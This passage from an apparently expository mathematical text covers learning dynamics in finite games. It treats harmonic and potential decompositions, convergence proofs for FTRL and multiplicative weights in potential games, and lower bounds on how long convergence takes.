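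Checking whether a game is harmonic adds little for two players, because a two-player game is harmonic exactly when it has an equilibrium that uses every action and is zero-sum after rescaling and shifting the payoffs. With three or more players, harmonic games are a separate class, and their payoffs need not add up to a constant. In continuous time, MWU repeatedly returns near its starting point in harmonic games, as Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024) proved for the equal-weight case in *A geometric decomposition of finite games*.

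### Two players with two actions

In a game with two players and two actions, A and B, the signs of four numbers determine the type of game. For each player, these numbers are how much more the player gets from A than from B when the opponent plays A, and when the opponent plays B. If none of the four is zero, there are 16 sign patterns, which fall into three types.

- **A dominant action** (12 patterns). At least one player has two advantages of the same sign. FTRL drives the inferior action's probability to zero, and play converges to the only equilibrium, which is strict.
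- **Coordination** (2 patterns). Both players want to match, or both want to differ. There are two strict equilibria and a mixed one, and with a small learning rate FTRL goes to one of the strict ones from almost every start.
- **Matching-pennies type** (2 patterns). One player wants to match and the other to differ. The only equilibrium is mixed, and current play circles it or spirals away.

If all payoffs are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the types have probabilities 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The earlier tests are consistent with this classification once we allow rescaling, because every coordination game here is a potential game for some choice of payoff units, and every game of matching-pennies type is harmonic for some choice of weights.

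### Splitting a game into two parts

Most games fail the exact tests, but every finite game is the sum of a potential game and a harmonic game. Candogan and colleagues proved this by treating the gains as flows along the links between profiles that differ in one player's action. The calculation is a least-squares fit. Choose a function φ on the pure profiles so that its changes match the deviators' gains as closely as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to φ(a) to zero gives, at every profile a,

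Σ_i Σ_b [φ(b, a_−i) − φ(a)] = Σ_i Σ_b [u_i(b, a_−i) − u_i(a)]

In the potential part every player receives φ, and in the harmonic part player i receives u_i − φ. The equation means that the gains in the harmonic part sum to zero at every profile, which is the harmonic condition with equal weights. The split is unique up to shifts.

This construction uses only payoffs, but Legacci and colleagues found the same split in the replicator dynamics by measuring distances with a metric that stretches space near the edge of the strategy set. Under this metric, the dynamics follow the steepest ascent of φ in a potential game. In a harmonic game, they preserve volume, so a region of starting points cannot shrink towards an equilibrium.

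### A worked example

Consider a game with these payoffs, player 1's first:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 2.75, 1.25 | −0.75, 0.75 |
| **Player 1: B** | −0.75, 0.75 | 1.75, 0.25 |

In the cycle that starts at (A, A), player 1 switches to B and gains −3.5, player 2 switches to B and gains −0.5, player 1 switches back and gains −2.5, and player 2 switches back and gains 0.5. These gains sum to −6 rather than 0, so the game has no exact potential.

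With only four profiles, the harmonic part must be the same at every step of the cycle, because its flow into each profile equals its flow out. The gains around the cycle sum to −6, so the harmonic part is −6/4 = −1.5 per step. Subtracting it leaves −2, +1, −1 and +2, which are the gains in the coordination game. The game is therefore the sum of the coordination game and Matching Pennies with its stakes multiplied by 0.75.

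*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) turns the split into a number between 0 and 1, called potentialness. The size of each part is the square root of the sum of its squared gains, and potentialness is the potential part's size divided by the sum of the two sizes. Here the potential part's size is √10, about 3.16, and the other part's is 3, so the potentialness is about 0.51.

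The two parts are nearly equal in size, yet FTRL converges. Player 2 earns 0.5 more from A than from B whatever player 1 does, so A is dominant and play goes to (A, A). Changing the stakes of the Matching Pennies part takes the game through all three types:

| Stakes | Type | Strict equilibria | Potentialness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | coordination | (A, A) and (B, B) | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | coordination | (A, A) and (B, B) | 0.76 |
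| 0.75 | dominant action | (A, A) | 0.51 |
| 1.25 | matching-pennies type | none | 0.39 |

### What the size of the harmonic part suggests

Bichler and colleagues found a similar pattern in random games. They ran the mirror-descent form of MWU for up to 2,000 rounds and counted a run as converged when every player was within a relative 10^−8 of a best response. Runs rarely converged in games with potentialness below 0.4 and mostly converged in games above 0.6. The pattern held on average when they drew 25 random starting points per game, but convergence rates varied widely among games with similar potentialness, so potentialness is a weak predictor for any single game.

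Potentialness predicts convergence partly because games with high potentialness are more likely to have strict equilibria. When Bichler and colleagues mixed the potential and harmonic parts of an auction game in varying proportions, learning began to converge at the point where a strict equilibrium appeared. Potentialness still helped predict convergence among random games that all had a strict equilibrium, presumably because learning reaches that equilibrium from more starting points when the harmonic part is small.

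A more serious flaw is that potentialness depends on the units of each player's payoffs. Multiplying player 2's payoffs in the coordination game by 100 lowers potentialness from 1 to 0.53, although the only effect on FTRL is to raise player 2's learning rate. The game in the last row of the table above is exactly harmonic under suitable weights, yet its potentialness is 0.39 instead of 0. It makes sense to put the players' payoffs on a common scale before computing potentialness, and to trust the sign classification over potentialness wherever the classification applies.

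Candogan and colleagues show that if two games' payoffs never differ by more than d, an equilibrium of one has a gap of at most 2d in the other. In the worked example d is 0.75, so (B, B), an equilibrium of the potential part, has a gap of at most 1.5 in the full game. Its actual gap is 0.5. But this bound doesn't show that FTRL will end up near such a profile. Candogan and coauthors later proved that players who take turns making best responses stay near equilibrium in games close to potential games. They left open whether FTRL does the same, and Bichler and colleagues' evidence on this question is experimental.

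### Games that fit no class

A two-player game with ten actions per player has 200 payoffs. The potential games form a subspace of dimension 119, and the equal-weight harmonic games form a subspace of dimension 101. Allowing for rescaling and weights raises each dimension to at most 120. A game with randomly drawn payoffs therefore has probability zero of belonging to either class. Bichler and colleagues also found that average potentialness falls as players or actions are added.

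In a three-player, two-action example from Candogan and colleagues, each player earns 1 for differing from the next player in a circle and −1 for matching. When all three choose the same action, each would gain 2 by switching, so no positive weights can make the game harmonic. At each of the other six profiles, exactly one player gains by switching, and following those switches leads through all six and back to the start. The game is therefore not a potential game, even after rescaling players' payoffs, because no potential could rise at every step of a loop. Its potential and harmonic parts are equal in size, so its potentialness is 0.5, in the range where that measure is least predictive. It also has no strict equilibrium. For a game like this, the payoff table rules out the simple classes but does not show where play will go.

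## Proving convergence in potential games

A game that passes the four-cycle test has a single function, the potential, that rises whenever any one player gains by changing strategy. The strongest results about current play under FTRL concern these games. Their proofs all begin by showing that the potential never falls along the path of play, but they differ in how they get from there to an equilibrium.

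### Why the potential rises

Write Φ(x) for the expected potential when the players randomise independently according to x. If player i alone changes strategy, Φ changes by exactly what player i gains, so a small change dx_i raises Φ by Σ_a v_i(a; x) dx_i(a). When everyone moves at once in continuous time, these contributions add up:

dΦ/dt = Σ_i Σ_a v_i(a; x) · dx_i(a)/dt

To see that no player's contribution is negative, take the best value that the regularised objective can reach, as a function of the scores:

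h*(y) = max_q [ Σ_a y(a) q(a) − h(q) ]

For each fixed q the bracket is a linear function of y, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. The slope of h* at y is the maximising q itself, so the choice map Q is the gradient of a convex function. Its matrix of derivatives H is therefore the second-derivative matrix of a convex function, which means that Σ_{a,b} v(a) H(a,b) v(b) ≥ 0 for every vector v. The scores grow at the rate v_i, so the strategy moves at the rate H_i v_i, and

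dΦ/dt = Σ_i Σ_{a,b} v_i(a) H_i(a,b) v_i(b) ≥ 0

With the entropy penalty, h*(y) = log Σ_a exp(y(a)), and H(a,b) equals x(a) − x(a)² when a = b and −x(a) x(b) otherwise. The sum then reduces to a variance:

dΦ/dt = Σ_i Σ_a x_i(a) [v_i(a; x) − u_i(x)]²

Under the replicator dynamics, the potential rises at a rate equal to the sum over players of the variance of each player's payoff across the actions in their mix. In the coordination game, with both players at probability p on A, the rate is 2p(1 − p)(3p − 1)², which is zero at p = 0, 1/3 and 1.

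The Euclidean choice map has kinks where an action's probability reaches zero, so H does not exist everywhere. In their work on constrained optimization, Anagnostides and colleagues avoid this problem by using the fact that, for projections, the change in the scores multiplied by the change in the strategies is at least the squared length of the change in the strategies. The potential then rises at a rate equal to the squared speed of play.

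The argument also works when players have different learning rates, because multiplying player i's term by eta_i does not change its sign. It therefore covers games that become potential games only after payoffs are rescaled.

### The step-size condition

In discrete time, each player reacts to strategies that the others are about to change, and a large enough step can lower the potential. In their paper on lower bounds, Anagnostides and colleagues show how small the steps have to be.

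Start with one player. The new strategy x_i^(t+1) maximises the regularised objective with scores y_i^t, and the old one, x_i^t, maximises it with scores y_i^(t−1). Moving from either maximiser towards the other strategy cannot improve its own objective. Write down these two conditions and add them. The two score vectors differ only by the latest payoffs, so everything else in the scores cancels. Strong convexity of h, scaled so that its constant is one, then gives

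Σ_a v_i(a; x^t) [x_i^(t+1)(a) − x_i^t(a)] ≥ (1/eta) ‖x_i^(t+1) − x_i^t‖²

Each player's new strategy does at least as well as the old one against the payoffs just seen. If the players take turns, this gain equals the rise in the potential, so the potential never falls, whatever the learning rate.

If they move together, the potential differs from the sum of these gains because of its curvature. Let L be the smoothness constant of Φ, meaning that the payoff vectors change by at most L times the distance the strategies move. The curvature then costs at most (L/2) ‖x^(t+1) − x^t‖², and

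Φ(x^(t+1)) − Φ(x^t) ≥ (1/eta − L/2) ‖x^(t+1) − x^t‖²

For eta ≤ 1/L the factor in front is at least 1/(2 eta). Adding up all rounds gives a bound on the total squared movement:

Σ_t ‖x^(t+1) − x^t‖² ≤ 2 · eta · (max Φ − min Φ)

MWU measures distance by adding up absolute changes in probability. Under this measure, L is at most (N − 1)ρ/2, where ρ is the range of the potential, because a unit of movement by one opponent changes a player's payoffs by at most ρ/2. The coordination game has N = 2 and ρ = 2, so L = 1 and any eta up to 1 satisfies the condition, including the 0.5 in the earlier examples. With ten players and a potential whose range is 1, the condition becomes eta ≤ 0.22.

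In the run from the even mix, the potential rises from 0.75 to 2, so the total squared movement cannot exceed 2 × 0.5 × 1.25 = 1.25. The actual total is about 0.31. Near p = 1, action A earns about 2 more than B, so each round divides the odds of B by about e^(0.5 × 2), or 2.7. After the eighth round, where the earlier table stopped, the gap keeps shrinking by about the same factor each round and falls below 0.001 in round 12.

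### Why a rising potential does not prove arrival

Since Φ is bounded and never falls, its value converges. The movement per round also goes to zero, because the squared movements have a finite sum. Neither fact implies that the gap goes to zero.

One reason is that the potential can stop rising at profiles that are not equilibria. Under the replicator dynamics, it stops wherever every player's payoff variance is zero. This includes every pure profile, because a player who uses only one action has no payoff variance. In the coordination game, (A, B) is such a profile, though both players earn 0 there and either could earn 1 or 2 by switching. The profiles where the dynamics stand still, called rest points, include every Nash equilibrium and usually many other profiles.

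Play could also, in principle, drift forever among many profiles with the same potential, ever more slowly, without approaching any one of them. With accumulated scores, play can stay at a profile that is a poor reply to current payoffs, as it does at the spurious fixed points described earlier.

For MWU with a constant learning rate, the argument works in most potential games. The next strategies depend only on the current ones, so any point that play keeps returning to must be a rest point. If the rest points are isolated from one another, play cannot keep moving between them because its steps shrink, so it converges to one of them. By the theorem on limits proved earlier, that point is a Nash equilibrium, provided that every action had positive probability at the start. The rest points are isolated in almost all potential games, but this can fail in simple ones, for instance when a player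 has two copies of the same action.

### MWU from almost every start

The argument so far does not establish which equilibrium the players reach, since mixed equilibria are rest points too. Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009), in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*, showed that MWU avoids nearly all the mixed ones. In every congestion game, from almost every start, play converges to the set of weakly stable equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is weakly stable if, when any one player switches to a single action from their mix, every other player stays indifferent among the actions they use. If the costs of the roads or servers are drawn independently at random, then with probability one all weakly stable equilibria are pure. Every finite potential game can be written as a congestion game, so this setting is broader than it sounds.

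This follows from the linear approximation to the replicator dynamics around a mixed equilibrium. The payoff to each of a player's actions does not depend on that player's own mixed strategy, so the diagonal blocks of the linear system are zero and its eigenvalues sum to zero. In a potential game the eigenvalues are also real, so unless all are zero, at least one is positive and deviations in that direction grow. They are all zero only if the equilibrium is weakly stable, meaning that if one player switches to any single action in their mix, the other players remain indifferent among the actions in theirs. At the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, where both players choose A with probability 1/3, the eigenvalues are 2/3 and −2/3. This equilibrium is not weakly stable, because if either player switched to A, the other would strictly prefer A.

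"Almost every start" leaves out a set of starts with zero volume, from which play reaches the unstable equilibrium. The learning rates must be small enough but may differ between players. *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* (2016) cites a related result by Mehta and coauthors for a discrete version of the replicator dynamics in two-player coordination games. In that setting, play reaches a pure equilibrium from almost every start as long as no row or column of the payoff matrix contains the same number twice, even if the game has infinitely many equilibria.

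### The boundary between two basins

In the coordination game we can write down the exceptional set exactly. Let x and y be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 choose A. The replicator equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3y − 1), dy/dt = y(1 − y)(3x − 1)

The ratio of x(1 − x)² to y(1 − y)² stays constant along every path, because the logarithms of both expressions change at the rate (1 − 3x)(3y − 1). *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) uses constants of this kind, called invariant functions, to predict which equilibrium a given starting point leads to.

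At the mixed equilibrium the ratio is 1, so any path that ends there has a ratio of 1 throughout. There are two sets of points with this ratio. One is the diagonal x = y, along which play leaves the mixed equilibrium. The other is the curve

x + y + √(xy) = 1

along which play arrives at it. This curve runs from one mismatched corner to the other and separates the two basins of attraction, the sets of starts that lead to each pure equilibrium. Starts above the curve lead to (A, A) and starts below it to (B, B). If we draw the starting strategies uniformly at random, about 74% lead to (A, A).

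The boundary depends on the regulariser. With the Euclidean penalty, x changes at the rate (3y − 1)/2 and y at the rate (3x − 1)/2 while both actions are in use. The distance of x + y from 2/3 therefore grows exponentially, and the boundary is the straight line x + y = 2/3. About 78% of starts lie above it. Some starting strategies lead the two rules to different equilibria:

| Start (x, y) | x + y + √(xy) | MWU reaches | x + y | Euclidean FTRL reaches |
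|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.20, 0.50) | 1.016 | (A, A) | 0.70 | (A, A) |
| (0.20, 0.48) | 0.990 | (B, B) | 0.68 | (A, A) |
| (0.20, 0.45) | 0.950 | (B, B) | 0.65 | (B, B) |

The discrete rules with eta = 0.5 give the same results for these starts. From (0.20, 0.50), MWU converges to (A, A), but over the first five rounds it lowers player 2's probability of A from 0.50 to about 0.38.

Larger games rarely have a formula for the boundary, but the potential can rule out some equilibria. Since Φ never falls, play cannot end at an equilibrium with a lower potential than the start. In the coordination game, (B, B) has potential 1, so any start with a higher potential, such as both players at 0.7, must lead to (A, A).

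### Euclidean FTRL from every start

Until 2026 there was no comparable theorem for FTRL in general, because strategies alone do not determine later play when the penalty is not steep. In October 2026 Anagnostides and colleagues proved convergence for the Euclidean penalty in continuous time. In every finite potential game, play converges to a single Nash equilibrium from any starting scores, even if rest points are not isolated. The equilibrium may be mixed and unstable, as it is when both players of the coordination game start at exactly 1/3.

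The proof bounds how far play can travel. Let ℓ be the value to which the potential converges, and let E = ℓ − Φ(x(t)) be the amount it has yet to rise. As shown above, E shrinks at the rate s², where s is the speed of play. This speed is at least the size of the potential's gradient along the face of the strategy space that play currently occupies, which is the set of profiles that use only the actions now in use.

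The remaining ingredient is an inequality due to the mathematician Stanisław Łojasiewicz. It applies to analytic functions, those that equal a convergent power series near every point. Near any level ℓ, the gradient of such a function is at least c · E^θ, for some constants c > 0 and θ between 1/2 and 1 (possibly 1/2, never 1). A strategy space has finitely many faces, so one pair of constants serves for all of them, even if play keeps moving from face to face. Hence s ≥ c · E^θ once E is small enough, and

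−d(E^(1−θ))/dt = (1 − θ) E^(−θ) s² ≥ c (1 − θ) s

Integrating the right side over time shows that the remaining length of the path is at most E^(1−θ) / (c(1 − θ)). The path therefore has finite length and converges, and its limit is a Nash equilibrium by the theorem on limits. The potential of a finite game is a polynomial, so it is analytic.

This proof does not give a usable bound on the number of rounds. The constants depend on the game and are hard to calculate, and the inequality applies only once the potential is within some unknown distance of its final value. The theorem also concerns the continuous flow. For discrete FTRL with eta ≤ 1/L, Anagnostides and colleagues, in their paper on lower bounds, prove only that the potential converges and that movement tends to zero.

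### A smooth potential on which FTRL never arrives

This argument does not work for every smooth function, meaning one with derivatives of every order. For example, e^(−1/x) is smooth but flatter near zero than any power of x, and its gradient there falls below c · E^θ for every choice of constants. Anagnostides and colleagues used such functions to build the earlier counterexample, outside finite games, on which continuous-time Euclidean FTRL improves forever without closing its gap. The gap is the first-order gain available from moving to another allowed point. In a game, it is the sum of what the players could gain by deviating.

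1. Two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, follow an endless path. As x₁ creeps up towards 1, x₂ swings between −1 and 1 along the curve x₂ = sin(πx₁/(1 − x₁)). The swings never stop, because πx₁/(1 − x₁) goes to infinity. Along the curve the objective equals −e^(−1/(1−x₁)), which keeps rising towards zero. Each full swing takes up to e², or about 7.4, times as long as the one before.

2. The construction adds 1,024 further coordinates, each confined to the interval from 0 to 1 and starting at 0. Each has its own short interval of x₂ values. Raising the coordinate improves the objective while x₂ is inside this interval and worsens it while x₂ is well outside. The intervals overlap and together cover the whole range from −1 to 1, so at every moment at least one of these coordinates offers a gain.

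3. During each full swing, x₂ spends at most a sixteenth as much time in any one interval as outside it. The losses outside exceed the gains inside, so the total score of every added coordinate falls over each swing. The next swing is longer and could, while x₂ is inside an interval, add more than the previous swing took away. Making the intervals short enough rules this out, which is why the construction needs so many of them.

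4. An extra penalty on the added coordinates makes their scores negative during the first two swings, and fades as x₁ approaches 1. From then on the scores never become positive.

Projecting a negative score onto the interval from 0 to 1 gives 0, so the added coordinates never move. The first two coordinates never reach the edges of their own ranges, so FTRL moves them exactly as gradient ascent would. But gradient ascent on the whole objective would raise an added coordinate as soon as doing so increased the objective, whereas FTRL would raise it only once its total score turned positive, which never happens.

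This construction guarantees only a very small gap, because the intervals are at most about 0.012 wide. Multiplying all the added terms by a large constant raises the gap without changing the path. The construction does not carry over directly to steep regularisers, which keep every coordinate strictly inside its range. It also fails for a lazy version of FTRL, in which the learner moves only when doing so would improve the objective by a set amount. This learner stops on the flat path, so the payoffs stay fixed and a profitable coordinate's score eventually overtakes the others.

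### What a large learning rate does

Suppose two players each choose one of two identical roads, and the cost to each is half the number of players on the chosen road. If both start on the same road and best-respond simultaneously, both switch to the other road, and they keep switching together forever. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) proves that MWU with eta = 10 approaches a similar cycle from almost every start at which the two players have the same strategy. In that cycle, both choose the first road with probability 0.145 in one round and 0.855 in the next. The Nash gap is about 0.30 in every round of the cycle, in a game whose payoffs differ by at most 0.5.

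This begins when the learning rate eta exceeds 8. If both players take the first road with probability p, its advantage over the second is 1/2 − p. Each round, MWU adds eta times this advantage to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Near p = 1/2, this multiplies any deviation from 1/2 by 1 − eta/4, which is greater than 1 in absolute value when eta > 8. The step-size analysis gives the same threshold. The potential has a range of 0.5, so L = 1/4, and the factor 1/eta − L/2 reaches zero at eta = 8. The bound from that analysis therefore cannot be improved for this game.

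The threshold falls as the number of players grows, so a learning rate that works in a small game can fail in a larger one. If N players choose between two roads and each road's cost is its number of users, players who start identically will cycle once eta exceeds 4/(N − 1), which is 0.04 for 101 players.

If the first road costs 0.25 per user and the second costs 0.35, play can be chaotic when two players start with the same strategy and use eta = 40. Palaiopanos and colleagues found a start from which play repeats every three rounds. By a theorem of Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke, a one-dimensional system with a cycle of length three has cycles of every length, and also an uncountable set of starts from which play never settles into any cycle. The paths from any two of these starts repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. From the even mix, the probability of choosing the cheaper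 road in successive rounds is 0.500, 0.998, 0.515, 0.997, 0.446, 0.999, 0.750. The last value is almost exactly the mixed equilibrium, where the gap is zero, but each round there multiplies a small deviation by about −3.5, so play soon leaves. Bielawski and coauthors showed in 2021 that forms of FTRL other than MWU can also produce chaos in routing games.

Both two-player examples depend on identical starts. If the players' log-odds differ at all, the player who leans more towards the first road faces an opponent who leans less towards it, and so moves further towards it relative to the other player. The difference in log-odds therefore grows in every round, at any learning rate, until the players settle on different roads, which is a pure equilibrium. On the cycle between 0.145 and 0.855, a difference of 0.001 grows to order one in about nine rounds. However, FTRL produces identical starts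 by default because all scores begin at zero. Giving each player slightly different random starting scores is a simple precaution.

In symmetric games with two actions, where a player's payoff depends only on their own action and on how many others play A, MWU cannot cycle if all players start with the same strategy and eta is small enough. Such a game always has a potential. If g(k) is the advantage of A over B when k others play A, the potential of a profile with k players on A is g(0) + ... + g(k − 1). Let D(p) be the expected advantage of A when everyone plays it with probability p. MWU adds eta · D(p) to the log-odds of A each round. If eta times the steepest slope of D is below 4, a higher p in one round always leads to a higher p in the next, so p moves in only one direction. In the game with identical roads, this allows any eta below 4, the same value as 1/L.

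A modified rule multiplies the probability of action a by 1 + eta · v(a; x) instead of exp(eta · v(a; x)), with costs counted as negative payoffs. Instead of eta ≤ 1/L, it requires only that eta be small enough to keep this factor positive. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that the potential then rises in every round of every congestion game until play reaches a rest point. If the rest points are isolated, play from any start that uses every action converges to a Nash equilibrium. They recognised the update as a case of a general scheme by Baum and Eagon. For any polynomial in the probabilities with no negative coefficients, multiplying each probability by the polynomial's partial derivative and rescaling raises the polynomial unless the probabilities stay the same. The expected potential plus a suitable constant is such a polynomial, with partial derivatives 1/eta + v_i(a; x). On the two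 identical roads, if all players start with the same mix, a single round at a rate close to the largest allowed takes them almost exactly to the even mix. However, the modified rule is not FTRL, because its strategies no longer depend only on total payoffs.

### Games near a potential game

Few games have an exact potential, so we would like approximate versions of these results. Being close to a game in which learning converges isn't enough to guarantee convergence. In *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011) give two games that differ only in one payoff, which is a small θ in the first and −θ in the second. When players switch one at a time to better actions, play converges to an equilibrium in the first game but cycles through all four profiles in the second, including one where a player could gain 2 by switching. Both games are far from every potential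 game, since the gains around their four-step cycles sum to about 4, and in a potential game they would sum to 0.

Closeness to a potential game helps convergence. The distance δ between two games is the largest difference between them in any player's gain from any unilateral switch, and the nearest potential game can be found by solving a convex optimisation problem. If players take turns making better responses in a game with h pure profiles, play ends up among the δh-equilibria, where no player can gain more than δh by switching alone. Under fictitious play with N players, average play ends up among profiles whose potential is at least the lowest found at any Nδ-equilibrium. If the game has finitely many equilibria and δ is small enough, average play stays in a small neighbourhood of one of them.

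These guarantees weaken quickly. Adding Matching Pennies with stakes s to the coordination game gives δ = 2s and h = 4, so the guaranteed gap for better responses is 8s. The gap is 0.08 when s = 0.01 and 6 when s = 0.75, the value used in the worked example of the last section. A gap of 6 is larger than the range of payoffs, yet learning in that game converges to (A, A) exactly.

The theorems do not cover FTRL, but the variance formula shows how far the same argument goes. Let S² be the sum of the players' payoff variances. The payoffs of the game and of the nearby potential game differ by a vector whose entries lie within δ of one another, so its variance is at most δ²/4 for each player. Under the replicator dynamics, the potential of the nearby game then satisfies

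dΦ/dt ≥ S (S − δ√N/2)

Φ rises whenever S exceeds δ√N/2. Since Φ is bounded, S cannot stay above any higher level forever, and play must keep returning to profiles where each player's actions in use earn nearly the same. Such a profile need not be an approximate equilibrium. For example, near the mismatched profile (A, B) of the coordination game, S is close to zero while the gap is close to 2. In an exact potential game, the proofs handle such profiles by showing that play converges and then applying the theorem on limits. In a game that is only near a potential game, play may never converge, so this argument fails.

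## Estimating how long convergence takes in potential games

Even in exact potential games, where play usually converges, none of the proofs so far gives a usable bound on the number of rounds. MWU brought the gap in the coordination game below 0.001 in twelve rounds, but in a potential game with five actions per player it can take more than 700,000 rounds, and larger versions of that game take far longer. The delay occurs because an action's score has to make up its whole past deficit before FTRL uses the action.

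### A spiral of payoffs

In the following game, player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and both receive the number in the chosen cell.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| **Row 4** | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Panageas, Patris and colleagues designed matrices of this kind in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (2023), and Anagnostides and colleagues adapted them to FTRL in their paper on lower bounds. The positive numbers form a spiral. From the 3 in the top left corner, player 1 can gain 1 by moving to row 4. Player 2 can then gain 1 by moving to column 4, and the players keep alternating through 6, 7 and 8 to 9. At every step exactly one player can gain, and only by moving to the next number. The cell worth 9 is the only pure equilibrium.

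Play follows the whole spiral only if it starts at the outer end. Against an even mix, the best row is 3 and the best column is 2. The cell where they meet is worth 8, so FTRL would begin one step from the end. To prevent this, Anagnostides and colleagues give each player a fifth action with very negative payoffs. They choose these payoffs so that, against an even mix, action 1 earns 0 and actions 2, 3 and 4 each earn −G, for some large G. After one round, action 1 leads by G, and both players use it with probability close to one.

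### Why each stay is longer than the last

Let S_k be the number of rounds that play spends at the cell worth k, and consider the player who can gain by moving on to k + 1. Their current action earned k − 1 per round during the two previous stays. At the cell worth k − 2 it was the better alternative, and at the cell worth k − 1 the player was already using it. The action they should now move to earned nothing in either stay, so it trails by (k − 1)(S_{k−1} + S_{k−2}). It catches up by only 1 per round, because it earns k + 1 while the current action earns k. Therefore

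S_k ≈ (k − 1)(S_{k−1} + S_{k−2})

The factorials satisfy the same equation, and in this game S_k is about G · k!/6. With G = 100, the stays are as follows.

| Common payoff | Player who can gain | Rounds spent there |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 100 |
| 4 | 2 | 400 |
| 5 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 6 | 2 | 12,000 |
| 7 | 1 | 84,000 |
| 8 | 2 | 672,000 |

Play reaches the equilibrium after about 770,500 rounds, and the gap is about 1 for nearly all of them. A smaller learning rate makes each switch more gradual but doesn't speed up convergence, because the number of rounds between switches depends only on the scores.

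During the 84,000 rounds at the cell worth 7, player 1 could earn 1 more per round by playing row 3, but has almost no regret at the end of them. Row 3 would have earned nothing before those rounds, so its total payoff has only just caught up with what player 1 actually earned. Total regret is then about 162, all of it from the first round. The history of play is therefore close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, while current play is still far from a Nash equilibrium.

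### From the example to a theorem

The calculation above treats each player as using one action at a time, but players using FTRL mix over actions. Anagnostides and colleagues handle this by dividing the run into periods. In period k, one player puts probability at least 1 − 1/(4m) on their action in the cell worth k, where m is the number of actions. The other player puts at least that much combined probability on their actions in the cells worth k − 1 and k.

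The proof has to show that play cannot skip a period. Actions outside the current pair fall further behind in every round, so their probabilities stay negligible by the inequality x(a) ≤ R/(eta · L) from the section on measures of convergence. The remaining risk is that the opponent reacts before a switch between the two competing actions is complete. With a learning rate of t^(−α), the switch takes on the order of t^α rounds. The opponent's next action trails by an amount proportional to t, which is much larger, so the switch finishes first.

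Writing T_k for the length of period k, Anagnostides and colleagues then prove

T_k + T_{k−1} ≥ ½ Σ_ℓ (ℓ − 2) T_ℓ, summed over ℓ = 4, ..., k − 2

Because the weights ℓ − 2 grow, the periods lengthen by ever larger factors. The total is 2^(Ω(m log m)) rounds, meaning at least 2^(c·m log m) for some constant c > 0. Until then, play is never an epsilon-equilibrium for any epsilon up to 1/(8m). The result holds for every learning rate t^(−α) with 0 ≤ α < 1 and every permutation-invariant regulariser, meaning one whose value stays the same when the actions are relabelled, including the entropy and the Euclidean penalty. For MWU with a constant rate of 1 and eleven actions, the constants in the proof give a lower bound of about 1.5 billion rounds.

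The tolerance has to be small because the gap dips during each switch. When a player has moved probability p from the cell worth k − 1 to the cell worth k, that player can still gain 1 − p, and the opponent can gain 1 − k(1 − p) by moving on to k + 1. The gap is the larger of these gains, and it is smallest at p = k/(k + 1), where both equal 1/(k + 1). In the example, the gap falls to about 1/9 as play passes from 7 to 8, then climbs back to 1. A program that stops once the gap is below 0.2 would do so at one of these switches, long before play reaches 9.

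The theorem is weaker relative to the range of payoffs, because the fifth action's payoffs go down to about −2mG, which makes 1/(8m) a tiny fraction of that range. Anagnostides and colleagues also give a version with all payoffs between −1 and 1, which replaces the one very bad action with many mildly bad ones. For the standard penalties, this requires more than m³ extra actions. The guaranteed minimum convergence time still grows faster than any power of the number of actions, but its exponent grows only roughly like the cube root of that number.

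### Fictitious play, with two players and with many

In 2023, Panageas and colleagues ran fictitious play on a game with four actions per player, in which payoffs rise from 1 to 7 along a spiral in the payoff matrix. The players spent 1, 2, 7, 27, 136 and 816 rounds at six successive action pairs before reaching the equilibrium in round 990. The recursion that gives these numbers of rounds predicts about 4.6 million rounds with six actions per player.

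For n actions, Panageas and colleagues prove a lower bound of order 4^n · ((n/2 − 2)!)^4 on the number of rounds before average play is an approximate equilibrium. The formula gives only 4,096 for six actions, so the bound is loose. It holds however the players break ties, whereas an earlier exponential bound for zero-sum games, by Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan, required ties to always be broken in a way that delays convergence. But the newer bound requires play to start in one particular cell, and the proof covers only tolerances below about 1/(3,100 n⁶). The FTRL theorem is stronger on both points, since it starts from the even mix and allows a tolerance of 1/(8m).

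Convergence can take even longer with many players. Anagnostides and colleagues consider n players with two actions each, so the pure profiles are the corners of an n-dimensional cube and each edge is a switch by one player. They use a path along the edges called a snake, in which only consecutive profiles are adjacent. With three players, one snake is 000, 001, 011, 111, 110, where each digit is one player's action. Every player receives a profile's position on the path, or 0 if the profile is off the path. At each profile on the path before the last, only one player can gain by switching, and that switch leads to the next profile. The last profile is an equilibrium. In the three-player example, if a player switches only when the other action is strictly ahead, fictitious play stays at the first four profiles for 1, 2, 6 and 22 rounds.

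If T_k is now the number of rounds at the k-th profile, then

T_k ≥ (k − 1) T_{k−1} + T_{k−2} + T_{k−3} − Σ_j j · T_j, summed over j = 1, ..., k − 4

The subtracted terms are new because a player with only two actions must keep returning to an old action, which may have earned payoff earlier and so needs less time to catch up. By induction, the positive terms outweigh the subtracted ones, so T_k ≥ (k − 1)T_{k−1} and hence T_k ≥ (k − 1)!. Play therefore stays at the tenth profile for at least 9! = 362,880 rounds.

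A. A. Evdokimov proved in 1969 that an n-dimensional cube contains snakes of length at least C · 2^n for some constant C. Fictitious play can therefore need at least (C · 2^n)! rounds, which is doubly exponential in the number of players n. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, this bound holds for an epsilon of about 1/2^n. Nobody has extended the result to FTRL with a small learning rate. Players who mix put some probability on profiles further along the path, which makes the path much harder to hide from them.

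### An upper bound for cautious players

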